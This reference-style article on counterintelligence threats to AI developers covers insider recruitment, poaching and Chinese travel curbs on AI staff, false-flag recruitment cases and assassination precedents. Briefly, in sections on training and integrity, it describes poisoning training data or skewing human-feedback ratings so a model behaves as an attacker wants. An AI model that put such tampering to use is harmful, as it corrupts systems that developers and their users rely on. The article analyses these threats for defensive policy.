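# Counterintelligence threats to AI development: people, false identities and training data

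## What counterintelligence is and what it protects in AI development

Counterintelligence is work to detect, block or exploit the activities of foreign intelligence services. For most of its history it protected military plans, weapons designs and the identities of a country's own spies. Since the late 2010s some former officials, mostly American, have argued that it should also protect artificial intelligence (AI). States see advanced AI as a source of economic and military power, and private companies build most of it. Frontier AI developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build the most capable models.

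A state that wants to obtain or sabotage a rival's AI can try to break into the rival's computers. Without breaking in, it can also hire away or coerce the few people who know how to build the systems, recruit an employee as a spy or place one of its own, or corrupt the data the systems learn from.

### The basic terms

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2023) defines foreign intelligence as information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organisations or persons. The CIA was gathering such information about AI long before the present boom, and was worried about Soviet progress in the field in 1964 (Mulligan, *Espionage in Our AI Future*, 2026). Much intelligence comes from newspapers, journals and trade statistics. Espionage is the use of secret means by an intelligence service to get information that someone wants to keep secret. Feith's *A New Counterintelligence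 Map for the AI Age*, presented to Congress in 2026, gives the example of Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb.

Sabotage is deliberate damage. A technician who wrecks a data centre's cooling system because a foreign service paid him to is a saboteur, even if he never reads a file.

An insider is a person whom an organisation trusts with access, such as an employee, contractor or supplier. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer convicted of economic espionage in January 2026, was an insider. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on personnel security, uses the word only for people who betray that trust. The wider sense is more useful here because a foreign intelligence service chooses its targets by their access, usually well before they have betrayed anyone.

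Two more words come from the trade itself. An intelligence officer works for the service; an agent, in MI5's *How Spies Operate*, the British security service's public guide, is someone who secretly gives information to an officer and is probably no professional. Cover is the false identity, employer or purpose behind which either of them works. Some officers pose as diplomats, others as business people, students or journalists, and a few live for years under false names and nationalities. The trade calls this last group "illegals". The FBI's investigation of a network of Russian illegals in the United States is a good plain example of counterintelligence, and one that Baker (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cites. (Jim Baker is a former general counsel of the FBI, and the work is a series of essays for the website Lawfare.)

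Counterintelligence differs from ordinary security in that it is directed at a particular opponent. Counterintelligence officers try to learn who is seeking access, what they are looking for and which members of staff they have already talked to. The definition in the U.S. Code covers only protection against espionage, sabotage and similar activities, but Executive Order 12333, which governs the American intelligence agencies, uses a broader definition that covers efforts to "identify, deceive, exploit, disrupt, or protect against" them. In practice, according to Baker, this includes arrests, turning an opponent's recruits into double agents, expelling diplomats, exposing operations publicly and warning people whom a hostile service has targeted. A company can warn its staff and publish what it finds, but it depends on a government for most counterintelligence work because it cannot tap telephones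 or expel anybody.

### How developers build a model

A model such as the one behind ChatGPT consists of a very long list of numbers, called the model weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers produce the weights in roughly three stages rather than writing them by hand.

AI development begins with data. Programs called crawlers copy pages from the public web, and staff add books, computer code, images and other data the company has bought or licensed. Engineers then write filters to remove duplicates and low-quality material. For a large model, the collection runs to trillions of words, so people read only a small fraction of it.

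The next step is training, which starts with the weights set to random numbers. The computer gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next word or word fragment, measures how wrong the prediction was, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this through the whole collection. Every text therefore has a small effect on the weights, which gives whoever wrote it some influence over them.

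A model at this point can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. The developer therefore has people write good answers and compare pairs of the model's answers, then trains the model further towards the answers they preferred. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Martin and Mercer observe that the people who do this work tend to be poorly paid gig workers whose ethical values are largely unknown. Both facts would help someone who wanted to skew the ratings.

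The finished weights are a file, and anyone who copies it and has suitable chips can run the model without paying for the work that produced it.

The file does not contain the know-how needed to train a model. Engineers have to choose the mix of data, the size of the model and the size of each adjustment, and they have to recognise from an odd bend in a graph that a very expensive training run is going wrong. Some of this know-how is in internal documents, but much of it, including the long record of what the company tried and abandoned, is only in people's heads. In 2018, Baker listed hardware, software, sensors and data as parts of an AI system for counterintelligence purposes, and added that officials also had to think about money and "uniquely talented people".

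### Three properties worth protecting

Specialists in information security sort harms by the property that the harm destroys. The scheme predates modern AI and fits it fairly well.

| Property | Meaning | A breach in AI development | What the owner notices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidentiality | Only authorised people can read or copy the asset | An employee copies weights or design documents for a foreign service | Often nothing, since the original stays where it was |
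| Integrity | Nobody has changed the asset without authority | Someone plants poisoned examples in the training data | Nothing, until the model misbehaves in a way that someone spots |
| Availability | Authorised people can use the asset when they need it | A state hires away or intimidates the few engineers who can run a large training job | The gap at once, the reason for it perhaps never |

Availability normally refers to machines and files, but it can reasonably include staff with unwritten know-how, because the company can use that knowledge only while they work there. The categories also overlap. An engineer who leaves for a foreign rival and takes documents damages both confidentiality and availability.

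The properties differ in how well an owner can repair them. A company can slowly train a new engineer to replace one it loses, but it cannot make stolen information secret again. Integrity falls somewhere between, because repairing it depends on whether the owner kept clean copies of the data. Data poisoning means deliberately altering or adding training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants, and researchers have done this in controlled experiments. Drake (2022), in *Protecting American Investments in AI*, pointed out that corruption of the source data is hard to diagnose without a verified, unmodified copy of the original dataset. If the source is unique and nobody kept a backup, the owner may lose the original data for good.

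### Why a well-defended network leaves gaps

Passwords, firewalls and encryption are meant to keep unauthorised people out of a system, but an insider is authorised to enter. Martin and Mercer write that insiders, unlike outside attackers, have legitimate access, understand the organisation and its security arrangements, and sometimes have authority over colleagues. Insiders also typically gain more access than their role gave them. Martin and Mercer consider the most dangerous insiders to be those whom a capable outside party, such as a hostile state, recruits and directs.

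They add that most known insiders turned harmful after joining, and that fewer joined with hostile intentions. If AI companies follow the same pattern, background checks at hiring would miss most harmful insiders. But known insiders are only the ones who were caught. A trained infiltrator is presumably harder to catch than a disgruntled employee, so the true share of infiltrators could well be higher than in the known cases.

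Data gets past the defences even more easily, because the developer's own crawlers fetch it. If someone puts harmful text on a page that a crawler visits, the text arrives with millions of harmless pages over a connection that the firewall is supposed to allow, and there is no intrusion to detect. The rating stage has the same weakness, because a contractor who submits dishonest ratings through the proper form looks exactly like one doing the job. Network defences also cannot detect a job offer to a senior researcher, because the offer does not touch the network.

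This section mentions two other threats, hacking and distillation, only for contrast. Both are technical, and neither needs a recruited employee or a tampered dataset. MI5's *Introduction to Cyber* divides hacking into network exploitation (theft) and network attack (damage). In distillation, an outsider sends a model huge numbers of queries and trains a cheaper model on the answers.

Intelligence operations can combine human spying with hacking. An administrator who hands over a password, for example, can save hackers months of work. David Shedd, a former acting director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told a House committee in June 2026 that China's campaign for American technology combined hacking, human sources, academic collaboration and commercial investment, according to Mangalorean's *US warns China stealing AI secrets*. China has repeatedly denied stealing American intellectual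 property, as Fox News noted in *Google engineer stole AI secrets for China, Senate hears in explosive testimony*.

### How the argument developed, 2018 to 2026

Baker's essays of August and September 2018 made an early case that states would try to "identify, steal, and corrupt" each other's AI, and he noted how little attention the question had received. He reasoned that AI promises large advantages to whoever leads in it, and that foreign services go after what their rivals prize. He therefore expected them to go after everything needed to build AI, including data, fast computers, money and the small number of experts. In the second essay, he wrote that adversaries might hire experts through front companies, so that the experts would not know for whom they worked, and would probably try to compromise insiders or plant them.

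Baker was arguing from incentives and offered no case of a state doing these things to an AI company. His emphasis is also dated. He worried most about states stealing data, because he held that access to vast amounts of it was what made AI systems good. His main example was the theft of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management, which held detailed personal information on everyone with a security clearance. He mentioned tampering with training data only in part of a parenthesis, though there is now an experimental literature on it.

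Four years later, Drake argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks that American intelligence agencies were buying AI to study foreign militaries and find strategic weapons but spending nothing comparable on protecting those systems or the industry behind them. He had been the first director of AI at the Defense Intelligence Agency. The federal AI budget, he wrote, might reach $4 billion or more in the next fiscal year, but the National Counterintelligence and Security Center had last updated its guide for companies in 2013, and the guide did not contain the phrase "artificial intelligence." The FBI had one official point of contact for industry, whose mission did not include protecting AI from foreign intelligence.

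Drake also widened the idea of an insider to include investors. A young company short of cash rarely asks where the money comes from, and a state that invests through a venture fund may get a board seat and access to confidential plans. Drake imagined a worse case, in which a state-owned firm openly buys a small stake in a Pentagon supplier and the Pentagon's own rules then require it to drop that supplier.

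The out-of-date guide shows that officials were not paying attention, but not that anyone was exploiting the lapse, and Drake's article is much weaker on the second point. Drake had also just joined Accrete.AI Government, an AI vendor that stood to gain if Washington took his advice. Still, his complaint has held up. In July 2026, H.R. McMaster, a former national security advisor, told the House Intelligence Committee that the shift to counterterrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to embed spies in American firms. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) also reported that the White House had told agencies to help safeguard advanced AI but had set up no dedicated counterintelligence framework for it, although it had issued such directives for quantum computing.

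David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, appeared before the same committee at a hearing that Legis1 listed for 2 September 2026. He argued that during the Cold War, the most sensitive American technology was in government laboratories, military sites and a fairly small group of defence contractors, all of which counterintelligence officers knew how to watch. Much of it is now in AI companies, chip factories, cloud platforms and start-ups, whose employees travel, publish, change jobs and work with outside contractors. That openness is part of why the companies do well, and Feith did not propose ending it.

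Feith named three threats to frontier developers: hacking, insiders and distillation. All three are mainly ways of taking something. His testimony leaves out corrupted training data, which both Baker and Drake had raised. This may only reflect what had made news by 2026, since theft had by then led to a conviction and the White House had made a public accusation of distillation. A government that organised its defences around Feith's list would still protect only confidentiality and leave companies to protect integrity.

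Feith's most original idea is the "counterintelligence threshold", the point at which a company's technology becomes valuable enough for a foreign service to want it. A start-up can cross it within months if a prototype suddenly works. The US government has no systematic way of noticing. According to Feith, it too often learns what is at stake only when the company wins a defence contract, suffers an intrusion or discovers a problem with an insider. In the last two cases, the foreign service has reached the company before the government has. He proposed that companies past the threshold get a named government contact, threat briefings, voluntary security assessments and guidance on insider threats. Binding duties would follow only for companies that took on classified information or sensitive contracts.

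Feith spoke of "identifiable thresholds" but did not say what they were, and without a test that officials could apply in advance, the idea does little to solve the problem it describes. The big AI developers crossed any plausible threshold years ago, so the question matters more for the firms around them. A small contractor that supplies labelled data or human ratings to a frontier developer may have no security staff and no technology worth stealing, yet still give an adversary a good route to the model.

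## Scarce AI talent as a target

The case for treating AI researchers as a target of foreign states rests on three claims: few people can build a frontier model, much of what they know has never been written down, and an employer who loses them cannot replace them quickly. If all three are true, a state can speed up its own AI, or slow down a rival's, by winning over a fairly small number of people or keeping them out of the rival's reach.

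American officials take the argument seriously. In *Safeguarding Academia*, an August 2025 bulletin, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center told universities that foreign adversaries understand that "acquiring top talent can be more valuable than acquiring the technology itself". The Chinese government apparently agrees, since in 2026 it reportedly began to require some AI staff at private companies to ask permission before travelling abroad. Even so, each of the argument's claims is only partly true.

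### How few people it takes

The number of AI researchers depends heavily on who counts as one. Digital Science, a research-data company, finds 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Washington Post article. No foreign intelligence service could hire away or frighten off a useful share of so many people, but most of them have presumably never worked on a frontier model.

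The author lists of a developer's own papers are a closer guide to its key researchers. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, counted 356 authors on the seven main papers that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had published by April 2026. Only 31 were listed on all seven, and an intelligence service could easily keep a file on each of them. Still, a name on every paper mostly indicates long service, and an author list doesn't show whether the work would have stalled without a particular person. Developers also need many people who are not star researchers. The South Korean journalist 이 reported in *20억달러 인수 뒤집고 출국까지 통제… 중국의 AI 인재 ‘방어전’* that Seed, the AI research arm of TikTok's parent company ByteDance, employs about 2,000 people, including engineers who run the computers and staff who prepare data.

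High pay is indirect evidence that AI talent is scarce. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*, Meta reportedly offered bonuses of $100 million to experts at other companies, and one founder claimed an offer of $1.25 billion over four years. No company offers such sums for people it can easily find elsewhere, but the sums also reflect how much companies spend on data centres. If a company is spending tens of billions of dollars on them, someone who can use them slightly better is worth a very large sum, even if a few hundred others could do the same.

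Dozens of people, rather than thousands, probably steer the technical work at any one developer. A country with several developers has several such groups, so the claim that talent is scarce is much stronger for a company than for a country.

### What a developer loses when they leave

DeepSeek published the weights of R1, the model that made it famous in 2025, and a paper on how it trained the model. ByteDance still hired Guo Daya, one of R1's main researchers, and Tencent hired Wang Bingxuan, who had worked on DeepSeek's early language models, as 이 reported. The two companies would have had less reason to hire them if DeepSeek's papers contained everything useful. But they may have wanted the men's general ability rather than anything they knew about DeepSeek.

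However, a good deal of know-how evidently spreads without anyone changing jobs. Chinese AI companies copy each other's new products almost at once, according to *China’s AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country*, a syndicated analysis in the Hindustan Times of 1 December 2026.

Chinese developers behave as if their people were hard to replace. For years DeepSeek relied on money from its founder's investment firm and took no outside investment, so its stock options had no market price and it had trouble telling researchers what they were worth. In June 2026 it raised about $7.4 billion from outside investors, after pressure to buy more computing power and pay staff better. By then ByteDance had lost several people from Seed to Tencent and other rivals, and it gave the remaining staff shares tied to the value of its AI business.

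Yet DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025 and V4 in April 2026, and the number of authors on its papers grew from 223 to 356 in a year. This suggests that a frontier developer can keep working after a few well-known people leave. But outsiders can't rule out that the departures slowed DeepSeek down, because they don't know when V4 would have appeared otherwise.

When someone changes employers, the new employer gains everything that person knows that its own staff do not, while the old one loses only what nobody else there knows, which may be very little. A lagging developer can therefore gain far more by hiring someone from the leader than the leader loses. A state that only wants to slow the leader down has a harder task, because it has to remove people whose knowledge no colleague shares.

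### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a developer has four people who can diagnose failures in a large training run, and each knows a different set of faults. Two of them leave just before a long run starts. During the run, twelve different faults occur, three in the area of each of the original four, and each fault stops the run until someone diagnoses it. Diagnosis takes two days for a person who has seen the fault before and ten days for someone who hasn't.

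| Situation | Faults the remaining staff know | Faults only the departed knew | Days lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four present | 12 × 2 days | None | 24 |
| Two gone, nothing in writing | 6 × 2 days | 6 × 10 days | 72 |
| Two gone, written procedures for four of the six faults | 6 × 2 days | 4 × 3 days and 2 × 10 days | 44 |

Losing half the group adds 48 days without written procedures and 20 with them. The third row assumes that a colleague working from notes needs three days instead of two, and that the pair who left did not document two of their faults, which seems realistic enough.

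The result depends on how much the four people's knowledge overlaps. If each could diagnose all twelve faults, losing two people would cause no delay in this example, because the faults come one at a time. The delay is also temporary. By the next run, the remaining two have seen every fault once and are back to 24 days, but the company now depends on two people instead of four and would suffer badly if another left.

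Written procedures protect a company when employees resign, but they also make its knowledge easier to steal. An insider can copy a fault-finding guide from a shared folder in a minute.

### Where top researchers work

MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute in Chicago, produced the best-known early count. It took a random sample of papers from the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and traced their 675 authors. American institutions accounted for 59% of them and Chinese institutions for 11%. By 2022 the shares were 42% and 28% (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*).

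China has since overtaken the United States as an employer of top AI researchers. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, traced 10,280 authors from NeurIPS 2025, about 40% of the total. China employed 41% of them and the United States 34%, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). Ma and Yang put the 2022 shares at 46% for the United States and 27% for China. These figures differ slightly from MacroPolo's, so it would be wrong to join the two series.

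The change came more from researchers never going to America than from researchers leaving it. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on the 100 people in the MacroPolo sample who had taken their first degree in China and were studying or working at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Meanwhile, the share of China-educated researchers who work in China rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025, by Ma and Yang's count.

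The United States continues to attract AI researchers. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* reported from the same study that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers working in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had moved from the United States to China. The China-educated share of AI researchers in the United States rose by four percentage points. These figures may overstate the country's current appeal, because many people in the sample chose where to study or work years ago, before the latest visa restrictions. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that the migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. The number of researchers already in the country can stay large for some time after arrivals fall.

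The conference counts include only people who publish, and the biggest American developers publish little about how they train their best models. Although a country's share of NeurIPS authors is a decent measure of its research base, it is a poor measure of how many people there could run a frontier training job.

DeepSeek's authors are a better sample for that purpose, though they represent only one company. Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, published in April 2025, traced the careers of the 223 people who wrote the company's first five papers. According to the Hoover Institution's own summary, it could establish the history of 201, of whom 171 were then at Chinese institutions and 15 had an American employer. Only 49 had ever held a research position in the United States, most for a year or less. In the June 2026 update, 145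 of the 271 authors with a known history (53.5%) had never had an affiliation outside China. This group included ten of the 31 people who signed every paper.

If American employers had kept all 49 of those researchers, DeepSeek would still have had most of its staff, though it might have lacked some of its best. The 80 authors in the update with any American affiliation averaged 4,108 citations, while the median for the whole group was 681. These figures are not strictly comparable, because a few heavily cited people can raise an average.

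A country can gain a great deal from one researcher's ordinary decision to return home. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten returnees in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and then founded Moonshot AI in China, whose Kimi models many American start-ups now use. Someone else might have built a comparable company without him, since China has many strong developers.

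None of these counts contains any evidence of espionage. They record where people studied and whom they work for.

### Hiring and talent programmes

Public debate tends to conflate five ways of gaining or removing AI talent: open hiring at high pay, state talent programmes, covert recruitment, pressure through family or legal status, and denial, which means keeping people from a rival through travel limits, exit bans or violence. The five differ greatly in law, and counterintelligence officers have no reason to treat them alike.

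Recruiting AI engineers openly is generally lawful. California, where most American frontier developers are based, voids almost all contract clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor. Engineers may take their skill and experience to a new employer, but not documents or trade secrets. Export controls also restrict some technical help to foreigners, even if nothing is stolen. A generous offer that a foreign company makes openly, wanting only the person's ability, is hardly a counterintelligence matter.

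The National Counterintelligence and Security Center makes this distinction less clearly. Its bulletin lists "talent poaching" among the threats to American research and tells academics that where they choose to work affects the economy and the country's future. This is fair as an appeal to patriotism, but it puts a lawful resignation in the same category as an offer from a concealed military buyer. A university that follows the bulletin too eagerly could treat ambition as a warning sign.

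Foreign governments organise or pay for state talent programmes, directly or indirectly, to recruit scientists and engineers. The Center says that association with one is not in itself illegal. Participants can break the law by hiding the arrangement from an employer or a funding agency, by violating export controls or by stealing trade secrets. An American university or agency may also refuse federal research money to someone in what US rules call a "malign" programme.

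Recruiters can offer large sums. A Chinese recruitment centre offered a materials expert at an American government laboratory $550,000 a year for research, plus subsidised housing and free education for the expert's family. China's Thousand Talents Plan, once the most prominent of the programmes, promised the physicist James Lewis of West Virginia University a living subsidy of about $143,000, a research subsidy of about $573,000 and a salary of about $86,000. In return he had to spend at least nine months a year in China for three years. Lewis got leave from the university by saying he would look after his newborn child, then spent nearly all of the semester in China while drawing his university salary. In 2020 he pleaded guilty to fraud, through which he had obtained $20,189.

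Charles Lieber, a chemist at Harvard, had a contract with China's Thousand Talents program for up to $50,000 a month and about $1.5 million for research. In December 2021 a jury convicted him of lying to federal authorities about it and of failing to report income. He spent two days in prison. In April 2025 he took a full-time post at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen, which gave China more of his time than the original contract had.

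Neither man worked on AI or was convicted of stealing secrets. But the Center writes that talent programmes reward people for stealing proprietary information, and that other participants have committed economic espionage. The Lewis and Lieber cases support the narrower worry that a scientist with a secret second employer has conflicting duties that nobody at the first employer can judge.

### Covert recruitment and pressure

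Recruitment is covert when recruiters hide whom they serve or what they want. Covert recruitment is a counterintelligence matter even if the first request looks innocent. The Center describes a South Korean consulting firm, which it says was a front for China's army, that offered American semiconductor experts more than $300 an hour to advise unnamed clients. In the United States, someone who secretly works under the direction of a foreign government can commit a crime without handling classified documents.

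Pressure can work on researchers who turn down money. A state can threaten a researcher's parents, refuse to renew the researcher's passport or threaten to reveal an undeclared foreign contract. Workers on employer-sponsored visas are particularly vulnerable because losing their job can force them to leave the country. Such threats are usually crimes where the victim lives, but the victim's relatives may live in a country where the government making the threats controls the police.

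In the Center's clearest example, an American court in April 2024 sentenced a Chinese student at a music college in Boston to nine months in prison for stalking and threatening a fellow student who had put up pro-democracy flyers. His threats included alerting China's security services so that they could go after her family. The same threat would presumably work on an AI engineer, but the case had nothing to do with technology and does not show that anyone has tried this. The Center stresses that its concern is the Chinese government and its intelligence services, and that Chinese people and Chinese Americans are often their victims.

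### China's limits on its own AI staff

The strongest sign that Beijing sees AI talent as scarce is how it now treats its own researchers. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported a much stricter policy, in an article The Straits Times ran as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Government agencies had told some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek that they needed approval before travelling abroad. Officials chose people by their importance to the country as well as by rank or employer.

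China had long imposed such limits on nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and managers of state companies, but applying them to private AI firms was new. In September, Bloomberg reported that spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). A researcher whose family has to stay behind has a strong reason to come back, although officials have not publicly said this is their purpose.

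Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and the industry ministry did not reply to Bloomberg's requests for comment. The reports are specific enough that some such policy probably exists, but nobody outside the government knows how many people are on the list.

The case of Manus, which makes AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), is better documented. Its founders started the company in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore. In December 2025 Meta announced that it would buy Manus for about $2 billion. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to a Financial Times report retold in The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders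 from leaving China*. The authorities had brought no charges, and Meta said the deal complied fully with the law. Mint's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country* noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

In April the planning agency ordered the companies to undo the deal. By August Manus was leaving Meta to become independent again (Stanciuc, 2026, *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block*). Hindustan Times reported that the ban on the founders' travel was temporary.

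Published law supports these measures. Rules that took effect on 15 September 2026 let government departments stop a citizen from leaving China if the person has violated technology export controls and may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. Zhou (2026) points out in *China's new exit and entry regulation* that the rules set no time limit for these bans, and that officials need not notify the person if doing so might affect national security or a criminal investigation. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told the news agency AFP that officials could define the offences vaguely and adjust them easily, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

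The ban could soon apply to more AI work. In October the commerce ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export-control list, including the weights and source code of very large models trained on sensitive data, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. If an engineer's unauthorised transfer of such technology counts as an illegal export, it can also be grounds for barring the engineer from leaving the country. The draft exempts open-source technology and research already in the public domain.

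Chinese law permits all of this, at least where officials follow the published rules. But the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects everyone's freedom to leave any country, and allows restrictions only where they are lawful and necessary for aims such as national security. China has signed the covenant but has not ratified it.

Washington also tries to keep expertise from China, though mostly by different means. Since October 2022 it has required Americans to get a licence before helping develop or produce certain advanced chips in China. It also refuses visas to some Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military. Ma wants it to revoke the presidential order behind the student restriction, because American progress in frontier AI depends so heavily on researchers from China. Refusing a visa may deny China some training,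 but it also keeps the researcher in China.

China's travel limits cannot explain the rise in retention to 69%, which came before them. Ma attributes the rise to American barriers and better opportunities in China, where pay has come fairly close to Silicon Valley levels. He told the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that "carrots are more important than sticks" (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*). The limits may even backfire. Several founders who had recently moved to Singapore cited the limits on relatives as a reason for not going back, and ambitious engineers now have an incentive to emigrate before they become important enough to be put on the list.

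### The killing of scientists

Killing scientists, the most extreme way to deny a rival their expertise, has a precedent in the nuclear field. Between January 2010 and January 2012, assassins in Tehran killed four scientists with links to Iran's nuclear programme. A fifth, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived a car bomb and went on to run the country's Atomic Energy Organization. In November 2020 gunmen or a remote-controlled gun (accounts differ) killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Israeli and Western officials regarded as the head of Iran's past work on a nuclear weapon. Iran blamed Israel for the killings, and Israel did not officially claim them. In June 2025, during a twelve-day war, Israel openly killed nuclear scientists, including Abbasi. Israel's ambassador to France told the Associated Press that at least 14 had died.

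The earlier killings caused no visible delay. Iran began enriching uranium to 20% purity in February 2010, a month after the first of them, and was also doing so at a second, underground plant by early 2012. Days after Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring more enrichment, and by April 2021 Iran had reached 60%. But enrichment is only the part of the programme that inspectors can measure. Several of the victims had expertise closer to weapon design, where a delay of years could have gone unnoticed. Sabotage, sanctions and diplomacy also affected the programme in the same period, so nobody can cleanly isolate the effect of the deaths.

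Opinions on the 2025 killings diverge for much the same reason. The Israeli ambassador expected them to set Iran back by years. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American non-proliferation official, told the Associated Press that the blueprints would survive and that the next generation of doctoral students could work things out. In a leaked early assessment, the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay from that month's strikes at a few months, and the Pentagon later put it at one to two years. Both estimates cover a campaign that also wrecked enrichment plants, and neither isolates the effect of killing the scientists.

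Killing a foreign scientist in peacetime is murder under the law of nearly any country where it happens. In war, a civilian scientist is normally a protected person, but lawyers disagree about whether weapons work removes that protection.

No comparable attack on AI researchers has been publicly established. The reported reasons for China's travel limits concern technology leaks and the loss of staff, not assassination.

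The Iranian experience is also a poor guide to AI. Iran's weapon designers formed a small, secret group that could not advertise for replacements. American and Chinese AI developers recruit from large labour markets, and if one of them lost its leading engineers, its domestic competitors would carry on. An attacker would have to strike several companies at once to slow a country down, and would be unlikely to keep that secret or avoid retaliation. But a short delay might matter more in AI than it did in Iran, because Chinese models often follow the best American ones within months, while Iran's nuclear programme has lasted for decades.

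## Recruiters who hide whom they work for

A foreign intelligence service usually needs a researcher's cooperation to learn what the researcher knows. Most people at an American AI company would presumably refuse to help someone who said he was a Chinese or Russian intelligence officer, so the officer has good reason to lie about whom he represents. False-flag recruitment means recruiting people while deceiving them about which country or organisation they will serve. The term comes from warships that flew another country's flag to get close to an enemy.

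### What counts as a false flag

In this kind of recruitment, the target is mistaken about whom they serve when they do the work. A false name or job title is not enough, because an officer under ordinary cover also uses one but tells the target, more or less openly, which service he represents before the target agrees to help. Elicitation, or drawing out information in conversation, involves no recruitment. An engineer who explains too much to a friendly stranger at a conference has leaked information but has not agreed to serve anyone.

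Honest headhunters also often leave the client's name out of a first message, so that competitors do not learn whom the client wants to hire. But the candidate finds out who the employer is before accepting the job, and the work really does go to that employer.

| What happens to an engineer | Whom she believes she serves | False flag? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A headhunter names the foreign company before she signs | That company, correctly | No, honest headhunting |
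| An officer posing as a journalist gets her talking over lunch | Nobody | No, elicitation |
| An officer posing as a diplomat admits which service he works for, and she agrees to help | That service, correctly | No, ordinary cover |
| A consultancy "in Singapore" pays her for reports that go to a Chinese service | A private client | Yes |
| A Russian officer claims to represent the intelligence service of a friendly country | The friendly country | Yes |

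A sham consultancy suits a target who would never spy for anyone, because an engineer who writes for one does not know that she is spying. If she would spy for the right cause, the recruiter can pose as a friendly country's intelligence service. She then knows she is spying but is wrong about which country she is helping.

### How a recruitment proceeds

In June 2026, the domestic security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published a joint account of how Chinese military intelligence recruits people online. The FBI published it in the United States as *Safeguarding Our Secrets*.

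A recruiter first has to find people with access. Job advertisements make this easier because applicants send in their own career histories. Recruiters advertise for foreign policy or defence analysts on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork, then rank the applicants by how likely they are to have sensitive information. The Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets* adds that helpers may research targets beforehand and that foreign services also try to recruit a target's friends and relatives.

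The first contact is harmless. Any interview takes place online. The candidate then writes a trial report that a well-informed person could put together from newspapers, on a topic such as international trade. Recruits earn between a few hundred and several thousand dollars per report.

The recruiter then says the client needs more privileged information, may offer more money for it, and at some point moves the conversation to an encrypted messaging app. The money often comes from the account of someone the recruit has never met. Each request can go only a little further than the last. The recruiter might first ask an AI engineer to summarise published training methods, then to describe how large developers generally organise a training run, and finally to explain why her own employer's last run failed.

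By this point the recruit may depend on the income. He has also left a record of payments and reports that could get him fired, and the recruiter can threaten to expose it. The allied agencies describe rising payments but no blackmail. The recruiter probably often doesn't need to make an explicit threat, since the recruit knows how the record would look to his employer.

Some recruits never learn whom their recruiter works for. According to the Government of Canada, recruiters may hide their real affiliation so that a target can plausibly deny having known it.

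### Yeo, Mallory and Nozette

Three American prosecutions document the method well, though none of them involved AI.

After Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean doctoral student, gave a talk in Beijing in 2015, people who claimed to represent Chinese think tanks paid him for political reports. He kept working for them after he realized that several were intelligence operatives. In 2018 he set up a fake consultancy under the name of a real American firm and advertised jobs online. More than 400 people sent him their CVs, about 90% of them American military or government staff with security clearances. Yeo passed his handlers the CVs that looked useful.

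Yeo also used LinkedIn to look for people who were short of money or unhappy at work. A civilian who worked with the Air Force on the F-35B fighter, an army officer at the Pentagon and a State Department employee all gave him information. He paid the officer at least $2,000 for a report on how an American withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China. Yeo said the reports were for clients in Asia, without mentioning the Chinese government. The State Department employee worried that he would lose his pension if he were caught, so he evidently knew he was breaking some rule. Yeo pleaded guilty in 2020 to acting as an illegal foreign agent, and a judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison.

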